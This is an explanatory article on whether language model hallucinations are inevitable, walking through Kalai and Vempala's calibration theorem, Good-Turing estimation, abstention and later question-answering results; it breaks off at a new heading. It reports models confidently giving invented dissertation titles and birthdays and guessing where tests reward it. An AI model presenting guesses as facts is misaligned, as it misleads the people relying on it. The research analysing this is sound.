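# Whether language model hallucinations are inevitable: the arguments from next-token prediction and from memorisation

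## What a hallucination is and what "inevitable" can mean

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Sometimes a model produces a fluent, confident but false sentence, which researchers call a hallucination. For example, when asked in November 2025 what the abbreviation PGGB stands for, three chatbots gave three different wrong answers.

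*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case. In May 2025 the team asked three popular models for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher and one of the paper's authors. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title and placed the degree at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third title and placed it at MIT in 2007. None of the models searched the web, and none got the title or the year right. Kalai finished in 2001. The team also asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

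All of these answers look plausible. The invented titles resemble those of real machine learning theses, and nothing in the sentences indicates that they are made up. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented court cases that they believed were real.

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as true. Neither "I don't know" nor a guess that the model marks as a guess counts. This is close to the definition in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, but many researchers use the word differently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that only 35% of recent hallucination papers define the term as confident incorrectness. The same paper re-evaluated 14 hallucination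 methods on two models and found that they mostly detect expressed uncertainty, which is not hallucination under this definition.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for any visible error in a model's picture of the world it is supposed to describe, including a summary that contradicts the document it summarises. Kalai and Vempala treat contradictions of a source document separately. Such errors can be found by checking the output against the document and then discarded, so they see no clear statistical reason why they must occur. The dispute over inevitability is mostly about statements a model makes from its training alone, without a source document. The more kinds of error the definition covers, the easier it is to prove that some of them will always occur.

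### How a model comes to state facts

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to give the token that actually followed a slightly higher probability. This is called next-token prediction, and the resulting model is called a base model.

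The training loss, called cross-entropy, measures how badly the model predicts its training text. The loss on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the training loss is the average over all tokens. The loss on a token is zero when *p* is one and rises as *p* falls. For example, say a sentence in the training text gives someone's birthday, and the date is a single token for simplicity. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 days has a loss of log 365 on that token, or about 5.9 with natural logarithms. A model that has stored the date and gives it probability one has a loss of zero.

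OpenAI points out that this procedure gives the model only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking them as true or false, and that the model has to approximate the whole distribution of text from them.

That is harmless as long as the model only predicts. Kalai and Vempala use the example of a sentence about Alexa Wilkins, who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because the reviews said it was divine. A phone keyboard is useful whether it suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". But a program can also use the same probabilities to generate text, one token after another. If it writes sentences of this kind by itself, the vast majority will be false, even though they are likely sentences.

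Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example dialogues, people's judgements of its answers, or rewards for good results. A base model continues a text, whereas an assistant is supposed to answer the question and, ideally, hold back when it has no answer. Kalai and colleagues list several post-training methods that have reduced hallucinations such as repeated conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Post-training also rewards something other than likely text, so a theorem about base models doesn't automatically apply to the chatbot that people use.

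### Calibration and abstention

Calibration, an idea from weather forecasting, links good prediction to false statements. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they give a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for the other percentages they give. A forecaster can meet this standard just by giving the yearly average chance of rain every day, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

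For a language model that answers questions, calibration means that about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which both papers by Kalai and Vempala reproduce, showed a well-calibrated base model and a less calibrated one after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that works with rewards. (Kalai and Vempala's theorem needs a version of calibration for statements that a model generates unprompted.)

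Calibrated probabilities can still lead to false statements. Suppose a model has no information about a stranger's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1 in 365. Those probabilities are the best possible without more information, but if the model has to name a date and draws one from them, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Its answer will look as certain as a sentence about Einstein's birthday, which is well documented.

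It could also decline to name one. Abstention means answering "I don't know", or otherwise not committing to an answer, and it makes it necessary to keep two figures apart: accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and the error rate, the share answered wrongly. OpenAI compared two of its own models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a test made up of factual questions:

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
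|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. gpt-5-thinking-mini gave fewer wrong answers mainly because it answered fewer questions. It answered 48% of them and got more than half of those wrong, so abstaining did not make it reliable.

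### Arbitrary and systematic facts

Whether a model needs to abstain depends on the kind of fact. Some facts are systematic, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523. Anyone who has learned how numbers work can get this right without having seen that pair before. Other facts are arbitrary, such as a stranger's birthday, which no rule or pattern lets one infer from other facts. OpenAI gives the example of a program that learns from millions of pet photographs. It can learn to label them "cat" or "dog" reliably, but it will always make errors if the label is the pet's birthday, no matter how advanced it is, because the photograph doesn't contain the answer.

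Models also get systematic facts wrong, but for other reasons. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it returned 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the correct count of one. A better model can therefore avoid this kind of mistake, but writing out steps can't supply the birthday of someone who never appears in the training text.

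The boundary is not perfectly sharp. What a person had for lunch is usually arbitrary, but a model can learn the pattern if that person eats the same thing in the same place every day. Arbitrary facts also differ in how often people write them down. Einstein's birthday is as arbitrary as anyone's, yet large models seldom get it wrong, because their training text repeats it many times. Models are most likely to get a fact wrong when it is both arbitrary and rarely written down. Kalai and Vempala note that titles of books and articles usually appear in many places, so their argument gives no statistical reason for models to invent references, although invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations. They suggest that a model's limited capacity may be part of the explanation.

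### Four claims under one word

People who call hallucinations inevitable may mean any of four things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The weakest sense of "inevitable" is that every false sentence has some non-zero probability. Language models commonly give every string of tokens a non-zero probability, so in principle such a model could produce any falsehood. Kalai and Vempala grant this in one sentence and don't pursue it, since a small enough probability makes hallucinations rare. Everyone in the debate can accept it, because the arguments from next-token prediction and from memorisation are both about how large the probability is.

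A much stronger claim is that base models have a minimum error rate, which in Kalai and Vempala's theorem depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once there, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The 20% is an illustration, not a measurement. The claim covers arbitrary facts and calibrated models, and Kalai and Vempala write that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". Li and colleagues at the company Lamini dispute the claim, arguing that models hallucinate because developers stop training before the models have memorised the facts.

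Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the idea that every conceivable system must hallucinate. Their system answers questions from a fixed database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. But people want a chatbot to do more than give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8. Whether a broadly useful assistant can come close to never hallucinating is a separate and harder question.

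Another claim is that every model gets some question wrong. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove a version of it in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, using the theory of computation. Their definition of hallucination is far wider than the usual one. It includes any output other than the single correct one, plausible or not, so even "I don't know" counts when the correct output is something else. Their proof doesn't show how often anyone would run into the errors. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that errors remain on infinitely many inputs, but proves that their probability can become negligible with enough good training data. Both results can hold because users may almost never ask the questions that a model gets wrong, even if there are infinitely many of them.

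The last claim, that every deployed system will state falsehoods at a rate that matters, is the most important to users. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reports that some researchers expect hallucinations never to be fully fixed. In Malinga's *‘Cognitive surrender’ fuels AI hallucinations* (2026), the start-up founder Willy Seyama calls false claims "a consequence of how large language models work as probabilistic next-word predictors". OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain", but concedes in the same post that GPT-5 still hallucinates. Both can be true, because a model that could abstain may still guess. No theorem about base models can by itself settle the claim about deployed systems, which depends on what users ask, what post-training rewards, whether the system can look things up and how many errors its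 users can tolerate. The relevant evidence comes from studies of why assistants guess and from measured error rates.

Press reports often treat these claims as one. *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, published in Scientific American in April 2024, discusses the proof by Xu and colleagues, the calibration result, the limited storage of models and everyday chatbot blunders as if "inevitable" meant the same thing for each. It does quote the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who considers the proof too broad to explain much about why particular errors happen. But it describes calibration as adjusting a model to favour certain outputs, which makes it hard to see what calibration has to do with predicting text well.

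Coverage of the 2025 paper was similar. An article in Live Science calls hallucinations "mathematically inevitable" and goes straight from the result about base models to what would happen to ChatGPT. Like Seyama, it also blames the errors on predicting one word at a time. But Kalai and colleagues write that their analysis does not rely on next-word prediction. They attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of text, whatever order it produces the words in. A library guide at Illinois Tech cites the paper alongside a Computerworld headline in which OpenAI "admits" that hallucinations are mathematically inevitable, and concludes that "we now know" they are. The heise online article *OpenAI Paper* has "apparently unavoidable" in its headline, but reports further down that models could decline to answer.

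## The argument from next-token prediction

Suppose a company trains a model on a million diary entries, and the same diarists keep writing new ones, many of which report lunches that no earlier entry mentioned. To predict diary entries well, the model has to give these lunches some probability, since otherwise it would treat real entries as impossible. But the training data don't show which of the conceivable new lunches are real, so the model can at best spread that probability over all plausible entries, almost all of which would describe lunches that never happened. If the model then generates entries, it will write about invented lunches roughly as often as real diarists write about new ones.

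Kalai and Vempala turned this intuition into a theorem, posted online in 2023 and presented in June 2024 at STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. The theorem sets a minimum rate at which a calibrated model generates falsehoods. Anyone with the training data can estimate the main part of that minimum by counting facts.

### Estimating what the training data lack

The missing mass is the probability that the next fact drawn from the source is one the training data did not contain. It can be estimated, even though it concerns facts the data leave out, by the singleton rate, which is the share of the sample that consists of items appearing exactly once. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed this method while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

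For example, if ten diary entries report the lunches A, A, A, B, B, C, C, D, E and F, three of the entries (D, E and F) report a lunch that appears only once. The estimated chance that the next entry reports a new lunch is therefore 30%. This rate is a share of all ten entries, not of the six different lunches.

In *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, Hsu (2025) explains why this works. If we set one entry aside, its lunch is new to the other nine exactly when that lunch appears only once in all ten. If we do this for each entry in turn, we therefore find a new lunch three times out of ten. On average, the singleton rate of *n* entries exactly equals the missing mass after *n* − 1 entries, and one entry makes hardly any difference when *n* is large.

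An estimate that is right on average could still be far off for a particular training set. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, showed how to bound this error with high probability. Kalai and Vempala use later refinements of that work to show that the singleton rate and the missing mass differ by at most 3√(ln(4/*δ*)/*n*) with probability at least 1 − *δ*. With a million documents and 99% confidence, the margin is about 0.7 percentage points. The bound holds for any source, however common or rare its facts are.

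### Facts, falsehoods and what the model has seen

Kalai and Vempala call an arbitrary, plausible piece of information a factoid, whether it is true or false. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that names an actor, a film and its director. Such a sentence is a false factoid if it names the wrong director. The theorem uses two probability distributions over factoids. The first, *p*, describes how often the source of the training text states each factoid. The second, *g*, describes how often the model generates each factoid when it writes documents without a prompt.

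The set of facts *F* contains every factoid that has nonzero probability in the source, and the set of hallucinations *H* contains all other factoids. Factoids that appear in the training data form the observed set *O*, and the rest form the unobserved set *U*. The missing mass *p*(*U*) is the total probability of unobserved factoids in the source. The hallucination rate *g*(*H*) is the probability that the model generates a factoid from *H*.

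In this framework, a true statement is one that appears in the source. In Das and Srivastava's (2026) restatement in *Innovation*, a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain. Kalai and Vempala say that defining truth separately would add notation without changing the result.

A tiny made-up source with four factoids shows how the pieces fit together. The training data happen to contain only the first two.

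| Factoid | Source (*p*) | In the training data? | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana had soup | 50% | yes | 40% | 50% |
| Ben had rice | 30% | yes | 40% | 50% |
| Cleo had a tuna sandwich | 20% | no | 10% | 0% |
| Dan had curry | 0% (false) | no | 10% | 0% |

The missing mass is 20%, the probability of Cleo's sandwich. Model 1 leaves 20% for unobserved factoids and splits it evenly between Cleo's true lunch and Dan's false one, because its training data doesn't favour either. It therefore hallucinates 10% of the time. With a million false lunches instead of one, an even split would put almost all of the 20% on falsehoods. Model 2 repeats only observed factoids, so it never hallucinates.

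### Calibration for a model that writes

Model 1 is calibrated and Model 2 is not, but calibration here means something different from calibration of answers. Kalai and Vempala's model answers no questions, so the relevant probability is the chance that it writes a given statement. Einstein's birthday may be beyond doubt and still appear in only one document in ten million. A model that writes it at that rate gets the frequency right, but the rate is not the model's confidence that the date is correct.

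A model is calibrated in this sense if, for every probability *z*, the factoids that it generates with probability *z* have an average probability of *z* in the source. Formally, the factoids are divided into groups, each containing those that the model is equally likely to generate. The distribution *q* gives every factoid in a group *B* the group's average probability in the source, *p*(*B*)/|*B*|, where *p*(*B*) is the group's total probability in the source and |*B*| is the number of factoids in it. The model is calibrated if *g* equals *q*.

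In the table, Model 1 gives Ana's and Ben's lunches 40% each, which is the average of 50% and 30%. It gives the other two 10% each, the average of 20% and zero, so it is perfectly calibrated. Model 2 has the same averages, but it gives the first two lunches 50% each and the other two zero. Miscalibration is half the sum of the absolute differences between *g* and *q* over all factoids, which is 0.2 for Model 2. It lies between 0 and 1, and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities that *g* and *q* give to any set of factoids.

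A model that copied the source exactly would also be calibrated, and it would never hallucinate, so calibration alone doesn't imply falsehoods. But in the example, nobody could find that exact copy from the training data without guessing that Cleo's lunch was real and Dan's was not.

A real model would give almost every factoid a slightly different probability, so if groups required exactly equal probabilities, most would contain a single factoid. Averaging within groups would then change nothing, and only an exact copy of the source would count as calibrated. Kalai and Vempala therefore group factoids with similar probabilities, setting the boundaries so that each group makes up roughly the same share of what the model generates. Their theorem holds for any number of groups.

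This definition of calibration applies to pieces of information, not tokens. The same fact can be worded in many ways, so the probabilities of individual words are a poor guide to how often a model states it. Kalai and Vempala mention trigram models, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. These models are naturally calibrated word by word, but they mostly produced gibberish, so hallucination was never much of a problem with them. Calibration based on meaning may be intractable to measure for a real model, however, since someone would have to recognise every wording of every fact. The well-known calibration curves for GPT-4 don't measure it, because they come from a multiple-choice test.

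### What the theorem assumes

Most of the assumptions describe conditions better than any real developer has. The source never changes, and the training documents are independent random draws from it. Each document contains at most one factoid, and none contains an error. Kalai and Vempala chose this easy setting deliberately. If a model has to hallucinate even with perfect data, outdated web pages and false claims in the training text can't be the whole explanation.

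The theorem also requires far more falsehoods than facts. The number *s* sets the ratio, with at most *e*⁻ˢ facts for every falsehood. A million falsehoods per fact corresponds to an *s* of about 13.8. This assumption seems safe for lunches, where anyone can combine a person, a date, a dish and a restaurant in countless wrong ways, and for citations, where plausible titles vastly outnumber real ones.

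The demanding assumption is regularity, which requires that, given the training data, every unobserved factoid is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability in the source. To state this precisely, Kalai and Vempala treat the source as a random draw from many possible sources. In one of their examples, the true facts are chosen at random from all factoids, and a random few of them are common while most are rare. The training data reveal some of the true facts but give no hint about the others.

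Real facts are seldom that regular. If each person eats one lunch per day, an entry about Alexa's tuna sandwich rules out every other lunch for Alexa on that date. Kalai and Vempala allow for this with a number *r*. No unobserved factoid may be more than *r* times as likely to be true as the average unobserved one, and the same limit applies to expected probabilities. For randomly chosen lunches, *r* can be as large as the number of people times the number of dates when the data already contain nearly every lunch. If half of the lunches are missing, *r* is about 2, because a possible lunch for a person and date with no entry is about twice as likely to be true as the average unobserved factoid.

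### The bound and an example

Under these assumptions, with perfect regularity (*r* = 1), the following holds with probability at least 1 − *δ* for any learning algorithm whatsoever:

*g*(*H*) ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3*e*⁻ˢ/*δ* − √(6 ln(6/*δ*)/*n*)

Of the last two terms, the one with *e*⁻ˢ allows for unobserved statements that happen to be true, and the one with *n* allows for error in estimating the missing mass. Miao and Kearns note that both are negligible for realistic amounts of data, so the floor depends almost entirely on the singleton rate and miscalibration.

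For the diary model, say that each of the million entries reports one fact and that half of the entries report something no other entry repeats. (Kalai and Vempala also imagine that half of all posts about lunches might be singletons. It is an illustration and not a measurement.) Say further that there are a million falsehoods for every fact, and that the result should hold with 99% confidence, so *δ* is 0.01. The allowance for lucky guesses is 3 × 0.000001/0.01, or 0.0003. The allowance for sampling error is √(6 ln 600/1,000,000), or about 0.0062. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the floor is

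0.5 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.0062 ≈ 0.49

so at least 49% of the factoids it generates are false. An *r* of 2 would only raise the 0.0003 to 0.0006. With 10,000 entries instead of a million, the allowance for sampling error would grow to about 0.06 and the floor would be about 44%.

Miscalibration matters much more. A miscalibration of 0.3 lowers the floor to about 19%. At 0.5, the right-hand side falls slightly below zero, and the theorem no longer excludes any hallucination rate. This doesn't show that the model is truthful, because a model can be miscalibrated either by repeating only what it has seen, like Model 2 in the table, or by generating only falsehoods.

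The floor depends heavily on the requirement of many falsehoods per fact. A birthday has only 364 wrong alternatives, so at 99% confidence the allowance for lucky guesses is 300/364, or about 0.82. This leaves no floor for any collection of birthdays in which 20% of the examples are singletons. Kalai and colleagues' 20% illustration relies on their later theorem about questions and answers, in which the corresponding term is only 2/364.

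### Why the floor holds

The proof shows that the probability the model assigns to unobserved factoids, *g*(*U*), can't be much smaller than the missing mass, and that nearly all of this probability is assigned to falsehoods.

Miscalibration is the largest difference between *g* and the averaged source *q* on any set of factoids. Applied to the set *U*, this gives

*g*(*U*) ≥ *q*(*U*) − miscalibration.

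Averaging can make *q*(*U*) smaller than the missing mass *p*(*U*) by shifting probability from unobserved factoids to observed ones in the same group. Within a group, this loss is at most the average probability of its unobserved factoids times the number of its observed ones. Regularity makes every unobserved factoid equally probable in expectation, so the expected loss over all groups is at most the number of observed facts divided by the number of unobserved factoids. This ratio is at most *e*⁻ˢ because the unobserved factoids include all the falsehoods.

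Some of what the model generates from *U* may be true by luck, and that part doesn't count as hallucination:

*g*(*H*) = *g*(*U*) − *g*(unobserved facts).

The model depends only on the training data and on random choices in training that don't depend on which unobserved factoids are true. Given the data, each unobserved factoid has the same small chance of being true, at most *e*⁻ˢ. Of the probability the model gives to unobserved factoids, the expected share that falls on true ones is therefore also at most *e*⁻ˢ, no matter how the model distributes it. A bigger network or a better training method can't change this, because nothing in the data distinguishes the true unobserved factoids from the false ones.

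On average, then, the hallucination rate falls short of the missing mass minus miscalibration by at most 2*e*⁻ˢ. To turn this into a bound that holds with high probability, Kalai and Vempala use Markov's inequality, which states that a non-negative quantity exceeds *k* times its average with probability at most 1/*k*. With *k* = 3/(2*δ*), the shortfall exceeds 3*e*⁻ˢ/*δ* with probability at most 2*δ*/3. The singleton rate exceeds the missing mass by more than √(6 ln(6/*δ*)/*n*) with probability at most *δ*/3. The probability that either bound fails is therefore at most *δ*, which completes the proof.

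### How much depends on regularity

The argument is most open to challenge at the step about lucky guesses, which works only if the model can't infer which unobserved statements are likely to be true. For people with predictable eating habits, *r* is so large that the bound becomes useless.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) make the same point about science in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. A discovery is a true statement that the training data do not contain, and under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions all such statements together get an expected probability of at most about *e*⁻ˢ. No learning algorithm could then make a discovery except by chance. But in real science, some untested hypotheses are clearly more plausible than others.

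Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a frontier of unobserved statements, each of which has a probability between *α* and *β* of being true. The other unobserved statements stay as arbitrary as before. On the frontier, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations lies between *α*/(1 − *α*) and *β*/(1 − *β*), so if every frontier statement has an even chance of being true, the expected ratio is one discovery per hallucination. The team also trained models from two families on data sets with different singleton rates. The models had to propose chemical formulas with given properties, or changes to DNA sequences that produce a given regulatory activity, and the correct outputs were newer than the models' knowledge. Higher singleton rates consistently led to more discoveries.

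This weakens the lower bound on the hallucination rate but doesn't remove its cause. A calibrated model still has to give unobserved statements about as much probability as the missing mass, but the more structure the facts have, the more of that probability goes to true statements. If every unobserved statement in the diary example had a 50% chance of being true, the expected hallucination rate would be around 25% instead of 49%. For a stranger's lunch on a particular Tuesday, though, the original assumption seems much more realistic.

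The bound needs both halves of the regularity assumption. If only the first half holds, so that chances of being true are equal but there is no condition on expected probabilities, the allowance for lucky guesses grows by a factor of about *n*. In the diary example it would be 300 instead of 0.0003, which leaves no floor. Das and Srivastava prove that even with only the first half, and however much training data there is, any model that generates unobserved statements will hallucinate with high probability. *No Free Lunch* (2024) instead looks for the minimal assumptions about the set of facts under which a generative model could learn not to hallucinate.

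### Why a much higher floor is impossible

Kalai and Vempala also show that calibration can't force a model to hallucinate much more often than the singleton rate. They do this by describing a simple algorithm that is almost perfectly calibrated and stays at or below that rate:

1. Memorise every fact in the training data and compute the singleton rate.
2. With a probability equal to the singleton rate, generate an unobserved factoid, choosing among all of them with equal chances.
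3. Otherwise, generate one of the memorised facts, again with equal chances.

The algorithm can only hallucinate in step 2, so its hallucination rate is at most the singleton rate. Its miscalibration is also small. It uses only two probabilities, one for observed factoids and one for unobserved ones, so the only possible error is the difference between the singleton rate and the missing mass. With a million diary entries, this difference is at most about 0.007 with 99% confidence. The algorithm would hallucinate at most 50% of the time, slightly above the lower bound of 49%.

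The model used to show that the floor is nearly the best possible would be a very poor language model, since it states a famous fact no more often than an obscure one it has also seen, but the proof doesn't require it to be useful. If a base model's error rate on some kind of fact is far above the singleton rate, calibration can't fully explain the errors. The model may be too small or badly trained, or its training text may contain errors.

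### The part that next-token prediction plays

Nothing in the proof mentions tokens. A popular explanation for hallucinations is that a model commits itself word by word, and can write a beginning such as "Adam Kalai was born on" before it has any true way to finish the sentence. Kalai and Vempala reply that, statistically, predicting tokens and predicting whole documents are the same task. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

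*D*(*t*₁ … *t*ₘ) = *D*(*t*₁) × *D*(*t*₂ | *t*₁) × … × *D*(*t*ₘ | *t*₁ … *t*ₘ₋₁)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens. Any distribution over documents can be written as such a product, including one that never produces a falsehood. A model that produced whole documents at once would still face the same floor if it were calibrated to the same source. Kalai and colleagues compare token-by-token generation to human speakers, who also produce one word at a time.

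The equivalence does not account for how much computation is needed. One can print a book word by word in a single pass, but writing one usually takes many rounds of revision. Kalai and Vempala accept that transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, may start sentences they cannot finish because of their computational limits. This would be a source of errors in addition to the statistical one.

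Next-token prediction does create pressure towards calibration, and Kalai and colleagues give a short argument for this. Suppose the statements to which a model gives more than a certain probability make up 60% of what it generates but only 50% of the source. Shrinking their probabilities slightly, all by the same factor, and raising the others to compensate would then reduce the training loss. At a minimum of the loss, no such change can help, so the two shares must be equal. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment. It covers only one dividing line between likely and unlikely statements, which is a weaker condition than the calibration in the 2024 theorem. Experiments are needed to show whether trained models meet either condition.

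A low training loss doesn't by itself guarantee hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala construct a model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and behaves like an ordinary language model the other 1%, so it hallucinates in less than 1% of its outputs. Yet its loss on a document is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits higher than the ordinary model's, because it gives every document at least a hundredth of the original probability. For a document of a thousand tokens, that is less than 0.007 bits per token. The model is useless and badly miscalibrated, but it shows that the theorem needs calibration as a premise and that a low loss would not be enough.

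### Which facts and which systems the floor covers

Since the theorem is about collections of arbitrary facts, Kalai and Vempala extend it to several kinds of fact at once. Each kind has its own singleton rate, miscalibration and floor, with slightly larger allowances for bad luck. A model can therefore have a high floor for lunches and almost none for celebrities' birthdays or references to papers.

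A fact may appear only once even in training text gathered from the entire web. For example, the minutes of a public meeting may contain details that nobody repeats elsewhere. Kalai and Vempala give two reasons to expect such facts. The first is that developers go to great lengths to remove duplicate documents. The second is that in many kinds of data, including those in which a few items are very common and most are rare, a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows. Neither reason supplies an actual singleton rate for a large training set, and without one the theorem doesn't yield a number for any particular commercial model.

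Kalai and Vempala concede that real text might also lower the minimum hallucination rate, because facts overlap. If Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday, then she has eaten at Salumeria at some point, and a model can infer the second fact from the first. Documents with several facts might also make models hallucinate less, and the proof wouldn't cover that case.

Kalai and Vempala's warning against calling hallucination inevitable concerns finished products. They regard their result as consistent with developers' existing practice of using post-training to reduce hallucinations and accepting worse calibration in return. In a December 2025 talk about the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said there was no reason in principle why post-training couldn't bring the rate down to zero. The theorem's minimum rate applies to what a calibrated model writes, even if the model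 is ideally intelligent. It does not limit what the model could find out about its own statements. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which a model's internal activity or its answers to follow-up questions helped to identify its hallucinations, and they see no conflict between those findings and the theorem.

The 2024 model also leaves out most of what happens in a conversation, because its language model receives either no prompt or the same one every time. Prompts can make hallucination more or less likely. If the prompt already contains all the facts, the model needn't add any, whereas a prompt such as "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named" has no true continuation that simply supplies the names. The model could still break off with a retraction such as "I have no idea", but Kalai and Vempala note that a base model is unlikely to do so if its training text contains no such retractions.

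## The same argument with questions, and with "I don't know" allowed

People use chatbots mainly by asking them questions, and sometimes the best answer is "I don't know". The 2024 theorem doesn't cover questions or that answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues add both in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in Nature in April 2026, seven months after the preprint with the questions about Kalai's birthday and dissertation. The first half of the article proves that producing valid answers is, roughly speaking, at least as hard as recognising them, and the second half is about tests that reward guessing.

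### A language model as a classifier

If dates are written in a fixed format, the question "When is Mia Holdner's birthday?" has 366 plausible responses. Two are valid, the true date and "I don't know", and the other 364 dates are errors. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains only valid responses, though any number of them may be abstentions. The error rate is the probability that the model gives an erroneous response to a randomly drawn question.

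In a second task, which Kalai and colleagues call "is it valid?", someone sees a question with a response and has to label the response valid or invalid. Half of the examples come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid. The other half pair a question with one of its false answers, chosen uniformly at random. Tossing a coin gives the wrong label half the time.

Nobody trains a language model for this task, but its probabilities can do the job. The rule is to label a response valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of false answers to the question. For a birthday, the threshold is 1/364. The misclassification rate is how often this rule gives the wrong label, and the theorem connects it to the error rate:

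error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| is the number of valid responses. If the number of responses varies between questions, |*V*| is the largest number of valid responses to any question and |*E*| is the smallest number of false ones. The last term, *δ*, is a calibration gap. It is calculated from the responses to which the model gives a probability above the threshold, and is the difference between their share of what the model generates and their share of the source.

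In a talk about the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala put the result roughly as "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate". He added that this can't be quite true, because a model could answer "I don't know" every time. Such a model can avoid errors without contradicting the result because its miscalibration, *δ*, is large.

### Why the inequality holds

The proof treats likely and unlikely responses separately.

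Among likely responses, the classifier's mistakes are false answers that it labels valid. Each false answer makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test examples for its question, because false answers fill half of the test and share that half equally. The model generates each of these mislabelled answers with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice that share. They therefore contribute at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

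Among unlikely responses, the mistakes are valid answers that the classifier labels invalid. Let *b* be the share of the source's responses that are unlikely. The source's responses are all valid and make up half of the test, so these mistakes make up *b*/2 of it. By the definition of *δ*, at least *b* − *δ* of what the model generates must also be unlikely responses. Valid ones can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's output, since a question has at most |*V*| valid responses and each unlikely one has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest, at least *b* − *δ* − |*V*|/|*E*|, are errors. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

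The proof makes no assumption about how the model was built or trained. Kalai and colleagues point out in the preprint that the inequality therefore also holds for assistants after post-training, models that write out their reasoning and models that search the web. But it may not be very informative about them, because their *δ* can be large.

### One unknown birthday

Suppose the source always states Mia Holdner's true birthday when the question comes up, but the question never came up in the training data. Four models could respond as follows:

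| Model's response | Error rate | Misclassification rate | *δ* | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 365 dates with equal probability | 99.7% | 50% | 0 | 99.5% |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 50% | 1 | none |
| Always 1 January (wrong) | 100% | 50.1% | 1 | none |
| Always the true date, by luck | 0% | 0% | 0 | none |

The first model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date invalid. This is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half of the test. Since no date is likely in the sense defined above, *δ* is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 363/364, if the true date is the only valid response, and 362/364 if "I don't know" also counts as valid. Both values are very close to the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

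The model that always abstains is no better than the first model at telling the true date from the false ones. But its only response counts as likely, and the source never gives that response to this question, so *δ* is 1 and the lower bound disappears. The model that always answers "1 January" has the same *δ* but is always wrong.

Developers can reduce errors by including abstentions in the training text, but only by as much as the source abstains. Suppose the source answers this question with "I don't know" 70% of the time and with the true date 30% of the time. A calibrated model that has never seen the date will abstain 70% of the time and spread the other 30% over the possible dates, so it errs in 29.9% of its responses, slightly above the bound of 29.5%.

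To avoid all errors, the model would have to abstain whenever its training data lack the answer. Pretraining doesn't reward this, because the people who wrote the text abstained when they themselves didn't know the date. If the model in the example raised its probability of abstaining from 70% to 99%, its expected loss on the question would increase by about 0.78. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that removing errors from the training text and adding abstentions would not prevent most hallucinations.

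### Why pretraining narrows the gap

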